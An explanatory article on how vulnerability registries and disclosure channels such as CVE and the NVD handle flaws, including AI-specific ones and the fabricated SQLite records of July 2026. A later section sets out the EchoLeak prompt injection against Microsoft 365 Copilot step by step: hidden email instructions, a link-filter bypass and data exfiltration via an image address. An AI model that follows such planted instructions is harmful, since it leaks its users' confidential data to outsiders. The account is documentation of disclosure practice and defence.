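# Vulnerability databases and disclosure channels for AI systems

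## How a discovered flaw becomes a public record

A vulnerability registry is a shared database that gives each known security flaw in software an identifier and publishes a record about it. The most widely used is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has run since 1999. A CVE number lets a software company, a researcher and a hospital's IT department confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Disclosure channels carry reports of a flaw to people who can act on it. They include security teams' mailboxes, web forms, bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reports, and public agencies that forward them. Registries and disclosure channels were both developed for ordinary software, but they must now also handle flaws specific to artificial intelligence, which is itself being used to find conventional software flaws. Abdullahi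 (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported in mid-November that the year's CVE disclosures had passed 100,000.

A flaw is any condition or behaviour of a system that lets someone breach a safety, security or other stated policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common AI reporting form, defines the word in nearly the same way. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a system's security. A product's maker is the company or group of volunteers responsible for it.

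### From a crash to a CVE record

Quillnet, an invented example, is an open-source library that loads saved machine-learning models from disk. A researcher feeds it thousands of damaged files. One has a header that gives a false length for a block of data, which causes Quillnet to write past the end of the memory it had set aside. After a few days' work, she uses the flaw to build a model file that runs a command of her choosing on the computer of anyone who opens it. The evidence at this point consists of the file, a crash log and a suspicious line of source code, all on her own machine and not yet checked by anyone else.

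A researcher who finds a flaw can publish it immediately or use coordinated disclosure, in which she reports it privately to the maker and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

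So she writes to Quillnet's security address. Good practice for this step is fairly settled. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, describes it. An ideal report includes a write-up, an impact assessment and a minimised proof of concept, meaning the smallest input that triggers the flaw. The maker should reply within a set time, such as two or three business days, and should keep these reports out of the customer-support queue, where staff may overlook them or let them leak.

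A Quillnet maintainer then opens the file on an isolated machine running version 2.3 and gets the same crash. He tries older releases and finds that 1.9 handles the file safely and that the flaw first appeared in 2.0. This is the best check in the process, because he has both the source code and the triggering file and can test one with the other. He might also have found that the crash came from a change the researcher had made to her own copy. If she had also reported the crash to an outside coordinator, the coordinator could have repeated the test. CERT/CC notes that each recipient of a report may need to validate it independently.

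The people who receive reports may not have time to check them. More than 700 people registered for a forum on AI-assisted discovery that the CVE Program (2026) held in July 2026, where participants complained of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated findings. Several speakers wanted reports to include a proof of concept, tests and, where possible, a proposed patch, which would shift some of the checking back to the person reporting the flaw.

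Quillnet's maintainer and the researcher agree to keep the flaw secret for up to 90 days. This embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because an attacker may find the same flaw and each additional participant could leak it. Hardly anyone can examine the claim during the embargo, either. The maintainer uses the time to add a length check and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. He sends the patch to the researcher, who runs her malicious file again and sees that it no longer works. CERT/CC's table of roles lists confirming the fix as the reporter's job.

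The flaw now needs a CVE number. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that the CVE Program allows to assign these numbers and publish records within an agreed scope. Large makers are often CNAs for their own products. Quillnet is too small to be one, so its maintainer applies to GitHub, the code-hosting company, which is a CNA. GitHub's staff can read the draft advisory and the maintainer's confirmation, and they can ask for the file. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) require "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists. Until disclosure, the number stays reserved and the public cannot see any details attached to it.

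On the agreed day, Quillnet releases version 2.4.1 with an advisory, and the CVE record becomes public. The record contains a description, the affected versions, a severity score, links and a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of mistake. Anyone, including attackers, can now compare the old source code with the new and see the missing length check.

Outsiders often have much less information. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces a record for a flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The record has two links, one to GitLab's issue tracker and one to the technical description and exploit. Both are labelled "permissions-required", so a reader without the right permissions has to trust what GitLab says about the flaw.

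### From the record to an alert

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies every CVE record into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Its analysts then add severity scores, lists of affected products and other details to some of the records, a process called enrichment. NIST used to aim to enrich every record. But submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the team could not keep up, even though it enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would enrich only priority records and would no longer routinely add its own severity score where the CNA had supplied one. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists the priorities: vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, software used within the US federal government,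 and critical software such as operating systems and web browsers.

Quillnet probably falls outside all of that. The NVD would list its record as "lowest priority", with only the maintainer's and GitHub's analysis, unless someone emailed NIST to ask for more. CISA might still contribute as an Authorized Data Publisher (ADP), an organisation that may add its own data to CVE records that others published. On the GitLab record, it noted no known exploitation and a "total" technical impact.

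The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.0 or more are high, and those of 9.0 or more are critical. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about whether the attacker can strike over a network or only on the machine itself, whether the attack needs unusual conditions, an account or some action by the victim, and how badly it would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula then calculates the score from the answers. Suppose GitHub's analyst treats the Quillnet attack as local because the victim opens a file on her own computer. The analyst's other answers are that the attack needs no special conditions or account, requires one action by the victim, and does severe damage on all three counts. Version 3.1 of the formula then gives 7.8. A colleague who answers "network" because people download model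 files from the internet, but agrees on the rest, gets 8.8. Both have applied the formula correctly. The scores don't reflect how many people use Quillnet or whether anyone is attacking it.

To find out which flaws attackers have already used, security teams check CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV). The GitHub Advisory Database holds advisories on open-source packages. Some come from maintainers and others from the NVD, and GitHub's staff review only part of them. OSV, which Google started in 2021, collects records from many open-source databases in one machine-readable format, tied to exact package versions. Feeds such as Sazabi's *A free CVE feed for agents* then merge CVE, OSV, GitHub and NVD data. This copying spreads warnings quickly, but it also means that matching records in four databases can all come from one person's entry in one of them.

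A company that uses Quillnet learns of the flaw from a scanner, a program that compares the company's installed software with the records. The scanner needs product identifiers to match the two. The NVD has traditionally used the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a string that for GitLab begins `cpe:2.3:a:gitlab:gitlab`, where `a` means application and the next two fields name the vendor and the product. A newer kind, the package URL (purl), identifies a package by where developers download it. For example, `pkg:pypi/quillnet@2.3.0` would mean version 2.3.0 of Quillnet from PyPI, the main site for Python packages. The scanner finds that entry in the company's inventory, compares 2.3.0 with the affected range (2.0 up to but excluding 2.4.1) and raises an alert.

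It never opens the malicious file. The company's engineers can confirm that Quillnet is installed and ask whether any of their services loads models from strangers, but few would reproduce the attack. By then, thousands of people are doing work because of a claim that two people have tested. At the CVE forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent product names and incomplete metadata add to this work by producing false positives that staff have to sort out by hand.

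### Bugs in the code and behaviour of the model

Quillnet's bug is in AI software, but any program that reads files can have one like it, and the CVE system handles it well. Other flaws are in a model's behavior. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its maker's policy forbids. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email, that the model follows as if its user had written it. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, which carries the catalogue's entry on this weakness, explains that language models treat all instructions as legitimate, so a model often has no way to separate the malicious ones from the rest.

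Makers tend to keep such behaviour out of the CVE system. OpenAI (2025), a CNA for its own products, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy and directs them to separate channels. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and frameworks, because models' susceptibility to hostile inputs is a statistical property that developers must manage when they design the application. NVIDIA has an interest in this position because such records could name its own products. But the CVE program's AI working group reported a similar finding to the CVE Board (2025), that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

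The rules allow more than this practice suggests. They forbid a CNA to refuse a number solely because the technology is AI, and their definition of a vulnerability includes behaviours that let someone violate even an implicit security policy. The GitLab record is about prompt injection. According to the description in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, an attacker could use it to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). That is a clear breach of confidentiality in a product with numbered releases, and GitLab could name the three that fixed it (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2). A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to provide a recipe for poison may be more alarming, but it doesn't steal data or break into a computer.

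*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors had no disclosure channel. Where it could compare the scope of vendors' policies, the acceptance rate was 90% for conventional security vulnerabilities, 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaking.

Even a willing CNA would have trouble filling in the fields, beginning with the version number. A hosted model runs on its maker's servers, and the maker can change a filter without changing the product's name. OpenAI generally reserves no CVE numbers for server-side issues. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. If a report names only "Claude", Anthropic's engineers cannot tell which system to examine.

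A flaw may involve more than one party. Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies, and a prompt injection can involve the developer of the model, the firm that built an assistant on it and the customer who connected the assistant to a mailbox. Each could reasonably regard the repair as someone else's job.

Quillnet's maintainer fixed the flaw by adding a length check, and the malicious file no longer worked on any updated copy. An AI model's maker can retrain the model or filter its inputs, but this usually only makes the attack succeed less often, and a reworded prompt may raise the success rate again.

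A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a maker testing a true report can fail to reproduce the flaw. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 50 attempts is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. It would take roughly 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Someone also has to judge whether a given answer broke the policy, and two careful people may disagree about that, while they would agree on whether a program had crashed.

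### False alarms, false all-clears and distorted records

A false alarm is a record of a flaw that does not exist. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to find bugs in Quillnet and submits the result, an overflow in a function that Quillnet does not contain. If a CNA with a long queue publishes it, scanners raise alerts wherever the library is installed, and engineers look for a patch that cannot exist. The CNA can correct this by withdrawing the record, which becomes a rejected record that nobody should use. If people disagree about the flaw, it may instead become a disputed record, which stays public with a note that someone contests it.

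The opposite failure is a false all-clear, in which a real flaw is missing from a registry, hidden by its status or played down. Quillnet's maintainer might have added his length check and left it out of the release notes. Security people call this a silent fix, and CISA's guide quotes CERT/CC's warning that users are far less likely to install one. With no record to match, the scanner would report nothing, and a company still on version 2.3 would have no reason to update quickly. Wrongly rejecting a genuine record has much the same effect.

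A distorted record describes a real flaw but gets the versions, severity or dates wrong. If the Quillnet record gave 2.4.0 as the fixed release, companies running 2.4.0 would see a clean scan but remain open to attack. If it left out the lower limit of 2.0, companies still on 1.9 would get an alert about a bug their copy never had. Correcting one field would fix either error. Withdrawing the whole record would stop the mistaken alerts, but scans would then miss the flaw for everyone on version 2.3.

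## CVE and the National Vulnerability Database: who checks a record

The CVE Program's general rules don't require anyone to reproduce a flaw before a record of it goes public. Quillnet's maintainer ran the researcher's file because he wanted to fix his library. If he had ignored her email, she could still have obtained a CVE number from people who had only read her write-up. The program's checks mostly cover who may assign the number, whether the evidence looks reasonable, and whether the record has the right fields.

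### What a CNA has to establish

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules use "MUST" for obligations and "SHOULD" for recommendations, and much of what an outsider might expect to be required is only recommended. A CNA must first decide whether a vulnerability exists. It should then assign a CVE number if it has reasonable evidence, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product falls within its scope.

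The rules don't define "reasonable evidence" and leave each CNA to judge it, so one may accept a crash log while another asks for a working exploit. In a difficult case, the CNA should consult others. If it still can't decide, it should assign the number anyway so that people can refer to the "Vulnerability-like" issue. This policy allows some false alarms in exchange for missing fewer real vulnerabilities. That tradeoff gets worse as chatbots make plausible reports easier to write.

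If a product's maker concludes that the product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but they don't have to agree if the maker denies it.

Every CNA publishes its scope, such as one company's products or the flaws that its own researchers find, and must not assign CVE numbers outside it. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't respond for 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. The Root must decide whether the vulnerability exists and, if it does, find another CNA to assign the number within a further 72 hours.

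Since the August revision, a CNA has this right of first refusal only if it offers a way to request a number without accepting terms that restrict anything needed to assign the number and publish the record. A company that accepts reports only through a bug bounty with a strict secrecy clause could therefore lose the right to assign first.

The first-refusal rule doesn't guarantee that the maker is contacted, because many makers aren't CNAs. When the maker isn't one, the CNA handling the request is advised, but not required, to make "a reasonable and good faith effort" to notify it, and a CNA of last resort may skip this step to save time. The programme doesn't impose a disclosure policy or an embargo. Quillnet's maintainer could conceivably have learned of the record from a user's scanner.

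A record must name at least one product that is or might be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in English and link to at least one public page other than itself. Fixed versions are recommended, and a severity score is not required. The linked page must contain information about the specific flaw, but the CNA's own advisory qualifies, so the link may lead to a longer version of the same claim from the same source. The rules also recommend that the page not require a login, but the two locked links on the GitLab record do. Software could check most of these requirements without establishing whether the flaw is real, and in July 2026 fabricated records about SQLite, a widely used database engine, were accepted.

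### MITRE's three roles and the last resort

MITRE has three roles in the CVE programme, so it can be unclear which one people mean when they say, as they often do, that "MITRE" decides whether something gets a CVE number. As Secretariat, it does administrative work such as giving final approval to CNAs' scopes. As a Top-Level Root, it supervises one branch of the programme's hierarchy and rules on disputes there. As a CNA of Last Resort (CNA-LR), it assigns numbers and publishes records when no other CNA covers the product.

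The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025) newsletter reported 469 CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) that August, three of them CNAs of last resort. Google, Red Hat, Japan's JPCERT/CC, Spain's INCIBE and the Thales Group were Roots under MITRE. CISA headed a separate branch that included Germany's CERT@VDE and CISA's own office for industrial control systems.

Suppose the Quillnet researcher never gets a reply and goes to MITRE. MITRE (2026) prefers the request to come from the maker, but it accepts one from the discoverer if the maker is unwilling or unreachable. She has to identify what is affected, categorise the flaw and express a good-faith belief that it is unique and valid. Before publication, MITRE assesses "to the extent practical" whether there is reasonable evidence and whether the essential details are public. It doesn't act as a coordinator, so she is still responsible for contacting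 Quillnet.

MITRE describes its approach as "breadth-first". It tries to cover many flaws and tends not to spend time adding severity scores and weakness types, because it knows less about the product than the maker does. It also argues that flaws reported by this route are more likely to be low-risk and in software with limited distribution. That may well be true on average, but fewer people are likely to be able to recognise a false record when it concerns an obscure library.

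MITRE says that AI has made 2026 difficult for everyone who produces or uses vulnerability data. For the second half of the year, it planned a form that asks for better data at the start, tools to help sort claims, and wider use of domain verification, which confirms that a request comes from the maker so that it can be processed faster. Quillnet's maintainer is a better source than a stranger using a chatbot, and domain verification would stop someone from impersonating him, but it wouldn't catch his honest mistakes.

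The CVE Program's 2023 process for products that their makers no longer support is unusually explicit about the lack of testing. The reporter has to explain how she found the flaw and supply proof, but the maker has no duty to investigate, since the work may be too expensive or even impossible. If the maker declines to assign a number, the CNA of last resort hears both sides and decides whether to assign one to what the document calls an "unvalidated vulnerability".

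The general lack of a reproduction requirement has one exception, which came about because of AI. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary CNA status for vulnerabilities that their models find in certain software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires a participating lab to provide "reproducible evidence" and human validation, and to point to the repository or download where others can get the product. The lab should also propose a fix where feasible, unless the maker doesn't want one. It may not assign a number to a flaw in a product whose maker is a CNA. For other products, it must contact the maker first and can assign a number only if no other CNA has done so after 72 hours.

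These terms also reverse the usual preference for assigning a number in doubtful cases. The lab must not assign one if an attacker could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real-world importance. The pilot runs for six months before a formal review. Its evidence requirement is an improvement because another person could repeat the test, but the lab handles the human validation itself, and nobody outside the lab has to repeat the test before publication.

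### Changing, disputing and withdrawing a record

A CVE record can be reserved, published or rejected. "Disputed" is a tag on a published record. The tag can be temporary or stay indefinitely, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, a CVE Program podcast episode with three members of the CVE Board.

Normally only the CNA that owns a record changes it. If Quillnet's record gives 2.4.0 as the fixed version but the fix came in 2.4.1, GitHub should correct it, although the rules let a CNA weigh the effort of an update against the age of the record and the value of the new information. In urgent cases a Top-Level Root can ask the Secretariat to step in. A CNA may also reject a published record, for example if it duplicates another or no vulnerability exists, but it must explain why. It must also explain a disputed tag. Members of the CVE Program must show the tag wherever they display the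 record, but a scanner built by a company outside the programme can ignore it.

Anyone can dispute a record or a decision not to create one, first with the responsible CNA, then with its Root and finally with the Top-Level Root. The CVE Program (2022) adopted the first version of its dispute policy in September 2022. Under that version, a case could go from the Top-Level Root to the Council of Roots, whose decision was final. A CNA had three business days to acknowledge a dispute and normally five more to decide. *CNA Rules* (2025), by VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, dates version 2.0 to 2 July 2025 and lists it as in force. According to the Program's newsletter, many people had found the old process complex and opaque, often like a "black box".

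Under the 2022 policy, a maker or third party could dispute a record if, for example, it lacked enough information for someone to re-create the flaw. Missing information did not prevent publication, so scanners might already have issued alerts by the time anyone objected.

In one dispute, which the CVE Board discussed without naming the parties, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) acted on behalf of a researcher over a flaw reported to a maker's CNA. MITRE put the two CNAs in contact, and they initially disagreed about whether the flaw was a vulnerability. The CNA that brought the dispute eventually published the record. The maker had the first chance to assign a CVE number but couldn't stop another CNA from assigning one.

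The other dispute ended in the maker's favour. In *a CVE dispute*, on daniel.haxx.se, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, discusses a bug in how curl matched some unusual host names with security certificates. His team had fixed it but judged the danger too remote to deserve a CVE number. MITRE first asked for the team's reasons on 10 February 2026, asked again in May and June, and agreed with the team on 24 June, four and a half months after its first request. MITRE's letter says it reviewed the material both sides submitted and doesn't mention a test.

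Few published CVE records are disputed or withdrawn. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE Board member Tod Beardsley counted 40,480 records with 2025 numbers. CNAs had rejected 1,648 of them by early January 2026, but 1,545 of those had never been published. CNAs withdrew the other 103 after publication, 18 of them following a dispute. That is about one in 380 of the roughly 39,000 published records. Another 120 were still marked as disputed.

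That figure counts only errors that someone noticed, cared about and managed to get corrected, so it can't be read as an error rate. Beardsley suggests that most records may be basically fine, or that the process may be so tiresome that people bother only when they are really annoyed. His figures can't separate the two explanations. The outcomes of disputes also vary from year to year. Among 2024 CVE numbers, 82 disputed records had ended in rejection and 105 were still disputed, a far higher share of rejections than for 2025.

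MITRE can be in the awkward position of handling a dispute over its own record. If its CNA of last resort publishes a bad record about Quillnet, the maintainer files his dispute with MITRE's Top-Level Root. Other Roots offer at least one level of separation. Red Hat, for example, hears appeals against the CNAs it supervises, and a party who disagrees with the result can then take the dispute to MITRE.

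### What NIST and CISA add

NVD analysts read a record's description, its references and any other public information they can find, but they don't test the software. From this reading they assign a severity score, a weakness type and a list of affected products. A careful analyst might notice that Quillnet's advisory lists version 2.4.1 while the CVE record lists 2.4.0. A false report whose details match across every source would be much harder to catch this way.

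In April 2026 NIST reduced even this second reading. CVE submissions were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. NIST had enriched 45% more records in 2025 than in any previous year and was still falling behind. On the day the change took effect, Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

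Records outside NIST's three priority groups (known exploited vulnerabilities, software used within the federal government, and critical software) now get the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also has a backlog that had been building since early 2024, and it moved the backlogged records that the NVD published before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category. It may return to them as resources allow. None of the backlogged records were in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, because NIST had always dealt with those first.

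Two smaller changes affect how errors are corrected. NIST used to reanalyse every enriched record that someone later modified, but it now does so only if it knows that a change materially affects its own data. If GitHub corrected Quillnet's fixed version after NIST had enriched the record, the old version might therefore remain in the NVD's product list until somebody emailed NIST. NIST has also stopped routinely adding a second severity score. This saves duplicate work, but it removes an easy way for readers to spot records that need a closer look, which was a large gap between the two scores.

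Vendors of security products have claimed that most AI libraries fall outside the priority groups. Three libraries make a fair test of this claim: PyTorch, which is used to build and train neural networks; Transformers, which runs published models; and LangChain, which connects language models to data and tools. None of them belongs to a category on NIST's initial list for one of those groups, "critical software", which includes operating systems, web browsers and security tools. The term comes from a 2021 executive order, under which NIST based its definition on attributes such as elevated privileges, control over access to data, and direct access to networks or computing resources. PyTorch arguably has direct access to computing resources because it runs calculations on graphics chips, although it normally does so through a driver and with the user's ordinary privileges.

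On a plain reading, PyTorch belongs in the federal-use group because American national laboratories train models with it, and Transformers and LangChain probably have federal users too. But an outsider can't easily tell which Python packages NIST counts as being in federal use. Whether the remaining group applies depends on the individual flaw. CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025, and a flaw in any of the three libraries would qualify in the same way once attackers had used it. So the vendors are right about critical software, but their broader claim is unproven. A company that depends on one of these libraries should check the status of each record rather than infer it from the library's name.

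CISA's contribution as an ADP is narrower and quicker to produce. Its analysts answer a few questions from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method for deciding how urgently to act. One question is whether an attacker could automate the attack, and CISA answered "no" on the GitLab record that CIRCL reproduces. CISA can also supply a score or weakness type that the CNA left out. These judgements help an engineer decide what to patch first, but CISA makes them on the assumption that the flaw is real.

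A newer kind of ADP data may improve accuracy more. The CVE Program's newsletter *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot in which Cisco, HeroDevs, Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and Siemens add statements to CVE records about whether a flaw affects their own products. If one of them shipped Quillnet inside a product that never loads outside files, it could state that the flaw doesn't affect that product, and its customers could ignore the alert. These companies have their products' source code, which NIST's analysts usually lack.

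CISA, which sponsors the CVE programme, wants better records in general. Its "Quality Era" framework of September 2026 proposes ways to measure record quality but sets no deadlines for improving it.

### When a flaw in an AI product gets a number

Two US bills from 2024 would have changed the databases to address AI. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, from Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have had NIST update the NVD and CISA update the CVE Program to cover AI vulnerabilities. Representative Deborah Ross's AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would also have had NIST adapt the NVD. A House committee approved Ross's bill, but neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

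The CVE Program's AI Working Group drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI-enabled products. According to the CVE Board's minutes, the playbook focuses on prompt injection and on deserialization bugs, where loading a saved model can run hidden code. Board members wanted precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit, since many arguments about AI flaws start with that distinction.

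The general CNA rules include a provision on defences that everyone knows to be imperfect, such as programs that try to detect malicious input. Getting past one should not count as a vulnerability unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw in its implementation. The rule doesn't mention language models, but it fits jailbreaks rather well. A maker could reasonably argue that its safety filter was never supposed to catch everything, so one successful prompt is no more a vulnerability than a virus that one antivirus program misses. The argument is weaker when the prompt also exposes somebody's data, because the security effect then goes beyond the bypass.

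Another provision helps decide whether a number belongs to a model or to the applications built on it. If products are vulnerable because of how they use another product, and that other product can be used securely, each vulnerable product must get its own number. If it can't be used securely, they must all share one. For prompt injection, the answer depends on whether developers can safely connect a language model to untrusted text. NVIDIA's view that developers must manage this in the application supports separate numbers. Anyone who thinks models can never reliably tell instructions from data would favour a single number for the model. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate numbers, so in practice the rules favour separate numbers for the applications.

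EchoLeak is a prompt injection that received a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711. Researchers at Aim Security, an Israeli company, found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and company documents. Their attack began with an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. The instructions were worded as if for the human recipient, and Microsoft's prompt injection filter let the email through. The victim didn't have to click on anything. When she later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email along with her company's files, and the email's instructions told it to put the most sensitive information it had into a web address.

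The attack still needed a way to get that information out. Copilot removed links to outside websites, but the researchers found a less common way of writing links that it missed. They used it to link to an image, which the victim's browser would load automatically, and put the stolen text in the image's address. The browser was supposed to block images from unfamiliar sites, so they sent the request through an allowed Microsoft service that would pass it on to their own server.

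Microsoft, which is a CNA for its own products, published the record in June 2025 with a severity score of 9.3. It had already fixed the flaw on its servers and said that no customers had been affected. The case for assigning a CVE number was strong under the ordinary rules, because the flaw let an outsider read confidential data. Besides the model's tendency to follow the instructions, there were also specific mistakes in how links and images were handled, which Microsoft's engineers could repair.

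The score was open to more argument. An analyst could agree that the attack worked over a network and needed no special conditions, account or action by the victim, but think it harmed only confidentiality and only within Copilot itself. The same formula would then have given 7.5. NIST's routine second scores used to reveal such differences.

EchoLeak also shows that outsiders can check little once a hosted service has changed. The rules provide a tag, "exclusively-hosted-service", for records whose products exist only on their makers' servers. Anyone can check the Quillnet record by installing version 2.3 and opening the malicious file, but nobody outside Microsoft can install the Copilot of early 2025 and send it the EchoLeak email. The public evidence for EchoLeak therefore now consists of Aim Security's account and Microsoft's confirmation.

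## The fabricated SQLite records of July 2026

In late July 2026 MITRE published a batch of CVE records describing serious flaws in SQLite and in an audio library, and withdrew them a few days later. SQLite's developers say their database engine is installed billions of times in phones, browsers, televisions and operating systems, according to the Dutch Security.NL report *'Kritiek beveiligingslek' in SQLite blijkt door AI gehallucineerd te zijn*. Outsiders can check a claim about SQLite far more easily than one about Copilot, because anyone can download version 3.41.0, read its source code and run queries on it. People who compared the SQLite records with the code found that the flaws didn't exist.

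### From publication to withdrawal

The reports came from programmervuln, a newly created GitHub account that posted 55 advisories about SQLite, the image library libraw, and ESP32-audioI2S, which plays audio on small circuit boards. MITRE had reserved the CVE numbers on 7 June, so the requests may have waited seven weeks. But a CNA can also reserve a series of numbers and assign them later.

MITRE published the first records on 27 July. One of them, CVE-2026-51302, described a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. An attacker who gets his own data into the released memory can sometimes take control of the program. According to the record, a remote attacker could do this to SQLite 3.41 with a malicious SQL statement (a database command). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026) shows that an automatic import copied the description into the company's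 bug tracker at 16:01 UTC the same day. The record soon had a severity score of 9.8, and Red Hat then rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum.

The first refutation came from a volunteer-facing part of the same bug tracker. *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite* (Nair, 2026), filed there on the morning of 28 July, asked the packagers of Fedora, a Linux distribution, to check another of the records. Less than five hours later, Petr Khartskhaev answered that this record and CVE-2026-51298 were "completely bogus reports". He wrote that version 3.41 didn't contain the code in question, the supplied test did nothing, and the only source was an unfamiliar GitHub repository. He closed the ticket, which settled the matter for Fedora but didn't change MITRE's records.

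The next morning, the Dutch national cyber security centre (NCSC-NL) published a warning about CVE-2026-51302, titled *Kwetsbaarheid verholpen in SQLite door SQLite Consortium* (2026), or "Vulnerability fixed in SQLite by SQLite Consortium". The warning stated that updates were available and listed 3.41 as the version with the fix. The CVE record mentioned no fix or updates and listed 3.41 as the vulnerable version.

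Richard Hipp, SQLite's author, objected publicly that afternoon in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026). Security analysts had been emailing him since the morning about CVEs he called fictitious. There were dozens, and a random sample contained no valid ones. He advised readers to assume that new CVEs against SQLite were probably fake. This advice was sensible that week, but anyone who kept following it could miss a real flaw.

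MITRE nevertheless published more of the batch on 30 July, including the audio-library record in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-51272* (2026). On the same day, the security company JFrog released its tests of six SQLite records. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, JFrog researcher Berger (2026) reports seeing Red Hat's score of 10.0 for CVE-2026-51302 on 29 July and finding it lowered to 7.6 the next day. The lower score did little to correct the record, because the flaw doesn't exist.

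MITRE rejected the records on 31 July. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026) shows that one was rejected at 14:34 UTC, just under four days after it was published, and the NVD copied the change about 40 minutes later. MITRE wrote in its notice that further investigation, which it didn't describe, had shown "it was not a security issue".

### Counting the records and tracing the scores

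Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, noted at the time in a message to a security mailing list, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, that only some of the 55 advisories had become published CVE records. Press accounts often treat all 55 as published records, but an advisory is only a text file that the account's owner could post on GitHub without anyone's approval.

Copies in public registries show that MITRE published at least 24 of the records. Nine of these are about SQLite and eight about the audio library. The other seven now show little more than the withdrawal notice, so their place in the batch is inferred from their numbers, dates and identical wording. At least five more numbers, including the one in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51248* (2026), went from reserved to rejected without a description ever appearing, and their place in the batch is inferred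 in the same way. What happened to the remaining 26 advisories is unclear. SC Media's *Bogus SQLite vulnerabilities highlight flaws in CVE pipeline* also wrongly attributes everything beyond JFrog's six records to the other two libraries, since at least three more concerned SQLite.

Even 24 withdrawals is a lot for the CVE Program. Tod Beardsley counted just over four times as many among all published records with 2025 numbers, and one GitHub account may have caused these 24 in a week.

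Accounts also differ on who called the flaws critical. Berger writes that the NVD did so and that CISA agreed. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* likewise says the NVD marked them critical before CISA added its data. The records point to CISA alone. On 27 July, NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) read "NVD assessment not yet provided". The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows that the 9.8 score was added in the same update as a set of answers about urgency, in a format that CIRCL labels as CISA's on other records. Akaoma's *CVE-2026-51244 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) reproduces NVD data for an audio-library record, which attribute the score to an outside organisation and mark it "Secondary".

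The NVD's website probably displayed a critical score that NIST's analysts had not set. The analysts may have done other work on the record, since Berger lists NVD product data that tied CVE-2026-51302 to version 3.41.0. NIST's decision in April to do less scoring can't explain a bad score that came from CISA.

CISA assessed the urgency by recording that a proof of concept existed, that an attacker could automate the attack, and that the technical impact was total. An analyst could have taken all three from the advisory. The first was correct in a narrow sense, because the advisory included a test input, but readers could easily take it to mean that someone had seen the attack work.

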